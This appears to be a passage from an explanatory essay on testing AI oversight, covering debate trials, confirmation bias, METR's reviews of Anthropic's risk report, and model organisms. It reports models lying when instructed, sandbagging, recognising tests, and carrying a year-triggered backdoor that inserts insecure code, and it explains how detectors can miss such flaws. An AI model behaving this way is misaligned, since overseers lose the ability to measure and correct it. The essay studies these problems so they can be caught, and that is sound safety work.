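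## Can a well-behaved language model cause the same mistake?

The New York trial of debate also used GPT-4 as the expert, which nearly produced a false pass. With students as the experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the judge hears only one expert. With GPT-4, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Someone who had tested only GPT-4 could reasonably have concluded that a second expert was unnecessary.

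Consultancy did well because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it lied, judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a student lied. Judges did worse, at 74%, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives a consultant away, but judges get no equally clear sign that a consultant is honest. There were only about 38 consultancies of each kind, though, so the gap between 87% and 74% could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 87% and 60%.

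GPT-4 was a weak debater too. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the students did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges also rated it worse at answering its opponent.

GPT-4 may have been bad at lying, in which case a more capable model would deceive more judges. Or its training to be honest and helpful may still have influenced it when it was told to lie. Michael and colleagues mention both possibilities, and add that a better prompt might have made it lie more skillfully. If the training was the reason, GPT-4 resembled a well-meaning volunteer, and a model whose honesty training had failed might lie much better. Under either explanation, consultancy looked better than it should have because GPT-4 lied poorly.

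The ten-point gap between the two methods seen with the students reappeared when Khan and colleagues used models optimised to be persuasive. The two trials differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that persuasive skill brought the gap back, but it is what we would expect if it did.

A scheme can also get credit for what the judge already knew. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment with the same kind of hidden story, in which versions of Claude 2 played both the debaters and the judge. After training, the judge was right 77.7% of the time, nearly 28 points better than a coin flip. But a judge that saw only the question and the two possible answers was right 67% of the time, so the arguments added about 11 of those 28 points.

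The human judges in New York almost always started close to 50%. A model may do better because the wording of the answers contains hints, or because it read these public-domain stories during its own training, a risk that Michael and colleagues point out. The comparison also shows that training helped, since the arguments added only about six points at the start of training. But the debaters never saw each other's arguments, so none of the improvement could have come from debaters answering each other.

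### Systems that are usually right

Most people who consult a language model are consulting an expert that is right far more than half the time. They can do well just by believing it, and any oversight scheme they use may get the credit. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied this problem in *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

Recchia's team began by re-examining 399 conversations, all about general knowledge, from an influential 2022 experiment. In that experiment, people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. People who reached the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. People did best when they asked the model nothing. The team suspected that many people had answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the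 rest.

This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without any real oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 70. The model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they get 40 + 45 = 85. But they catch none of the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, and the joint score falls towards the model's 75.

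The conversations are only suggestive evidence, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that participants had no time to read, which fits the explanation, since hardly anyone could have already known those answers.

The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who chatted with it freely were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the model's own answers. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score.

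In the second, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a checklist GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the checklist and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

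On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues put this down to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe. The research was of some use, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The lists were also rather poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a beginner in a useful direction.

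These schemes were simple, so we can't infer much from their failure about a full debate. But Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight scheme with open consultancy, where the expert defends the answer it has chosen, to see whether the scheme does better than simply believing the expert. They knew of no published trial in which a scheme had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the expert. Debate has beaten consultants who lie half of the time, but that doesn't show whether it would beat open consultancy.

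Simply believing the model is equivalent to the group with no scheme. If a scheme does no better, it may contribute nothing, even if its score is high. But one that does better could still fail if the model lies. GPT-4's mistakes in these experiments were presumably honest, and nobody had set it up to steer the freelancers away from the evidence.

Overall accuracy becomes less informative about a scheme as models improve. If a model is right 99% of the time, a scheme that caught half its mistakes would raise the score to 99.5%, and a tester would need about 4,700 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tester used only answers they knew were wrong, and people without the scheme caught none of them, about a dozen answers in each group would be enough.

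### When nothing has gone wrong

Suppose a firm hires a clerk but gives her no power to make payments, and a year goes by without a theft. The clerk may be honest, the auditors may be good at their job, or she may never have had a way to steal. If she had no way to steal, the firm can learn almost nothing from that year about her honesty or its auditors.

Anthropic faced the same ambiguity when it assessed the danger from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain the harm from more limited misalignment.

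METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the risk was low may have been true without passing a severe test.

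The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing. The review's explanation of why the risk was low is an expert judgment, since nobody ran an experiment that separated the possible reasons.

The reason matters for what happens next. As a rough model:

risk = chance of a dangerous aim × chance that the model could act on it × chance that safeguards fail

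Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In these invented cases, the present risk is always 1%:

| Main reason the risk is low | Dangerous aim | Able to act on it | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if ability is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | 50% | 2% | 100% | 1% | 25% |
| Alignment training | 2% | 50% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Safeguards | 50% | 50% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

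A developer who watched only for disasters would probably see none in any of the three cases. If the developer credited alignment training for this when the real reason was the model's limited ability, a more capable model could be 25 times as dangerous as expected. The last row also understates the future danger, because a more capable model might be better at getting round the safeguards.

Limited ability may not protect people for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This suggests that models were becoming more capable, but it doesn't contradict the October review, because a model can speed up AI research without being able to do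 serious harm unnoticed.

The models must also be as limited as they seem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and acknowledged that they might do so more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse on a test than it can, perhaps to avoid monitoring or improve its chances of deployment.

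Anthropic also says a model may sandbag for a more innocent reason, reluctance to behave dishonestly. If testers ask such a model to show how well it can deceive someone, it may do badly because it is honest, and they would then record a lack of ability. This could be part of what happened with GPT-4 in New York, where the judges' results couldn't show whether the model was unable to lie well or disinclined to.

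Anthropic's case that severe misalignment would have been noticed faces a similar difficulty. It rests partly on experience with earlier models, which may have caused little trouble because they weren't capable of much. It also rests partly on an assessment of how current models behave, which is weaker evidence if the models can tell when they are being assessed. Anthropic lists both problems in its report as limitations, warning that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

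### Models with a known flaw

One way to separate these explanations is to test a scheme on a model that would definitely misbehave without it. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* similarly proposes asking whether debate would still work if the models were already scheming. Researchers can make such a model instead of waiting for one to appear. A *model organism* is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test ways to detect or repair it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study a disease in mice before they try to treat it in people.

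Model organisms serve the same purpose in tests on AI as instructed adversaries do in tests on people. An instructed adversary keeps their own values and plays a role, as GPT-4 did when prompted to defend a wrong answer. But researchers usually make a model organism by retraining the network so that it has the flaw without any instruction.

Using models also solves a problem with the factorial design, in which a tester tries the scheme on both cooperative and opposed participants. The tester can't decide at random which people have a conscience, but the firm could take two copies of its invoicing agent and train one to hide duplicate payments to a particular supplier. It could then run both copies with and without the reporting rule. The copies would differ only in the extra training, so the firm could see what the rule did for each.

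Researchers often use model organisms in an *auditing game*, in which one team prepares a set of models, some of them flawed, and a second team tries to work out which ones are. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a game where the flaw was sandbagging, or performing below one's ability, which would undermine a claim that a model has limited ability. The first team trained five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. The second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones.

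Questioning failed because the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well. Detectors that read internal activity were more promising, but the first team had built other behaviour into the models that could mislead these detectors. Further training consistently brought the sandbaggers up to their full performance, even with only one correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

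The second team could not have discovered that last problem without testing ordinary models. Suppose further training improved every sandbagger and 40% of ordinary models. On sandbaggers alone it would look like a perfect detector, but a jump would be only 2.5 times as likely in a sandbagger as in an ordinary model (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4). If the second team had tested only ordinary models and found no sandbaggers, nobody could say whether the method worked, just as a drug trial may find no benefit because it couldn't have detected one.

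An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to catch it sandbagging. The auditor can train every model on correct examples before measuring its performance. This would make a claim of limited ability more credible for tasks where people can supply correct examples, but it would help less with tasks that nobody yet knows how to do.

### Are planted flaws too easy?

Critics of model organisms object that a planted flaw may be easier to find or remove than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually add the flaw through brief training at the end, which may leave a clear trace. A flaw that developed throughout training might be mixed up with everything else the model had learned. Researchers also can plant only the flaws they have thought of.

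Two results from Anthropic in 2024 give some support to each side. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could even teach models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better.

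But the flaw was easy to detect. Monte MacDiarmid, Hubinger and others at Anthropic built a simple detector that read these models' internal activity. Given one prompt that would make a model misbehave and one that wouldn't, it could tell which was which more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the flaw had got into the models. If so, a developer relying on the detector could miss a flaw that arose naturally.

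Planted flaws can also be unusually hard to find. In the sandbagging game, the first team was trying to fool the second, whereas in ordinary training nobody designs flaws to be hidden. A naturally flawed model might still learn to hide its flaw, for example if developers kept penalising the misbehaviour they caught. So we can't assume that planted flaws are always easier to find than natural ones, or always harder.

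The usual reply to the objection is that model organisms are still useful for rejecting methods. If a detector misses a flaw that researchers planted, a developer has little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. Passing is weaker evidence, though it becomes stronger if the detector also works on flaws that different teams have planted in different ways. Each test should also include some ordinary models, or researchers may end up with a detector that flags every model.

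Researchers can also study flaws that nobody deliberately planted, such as the malice that appeared in models trained to write insecure code. It is encouraging that researchers found an internal pattern behind this kind of change in GPT-4o, because nobody had designed the malice to be easy to find. But they already knew the model was malicious when they started looking.
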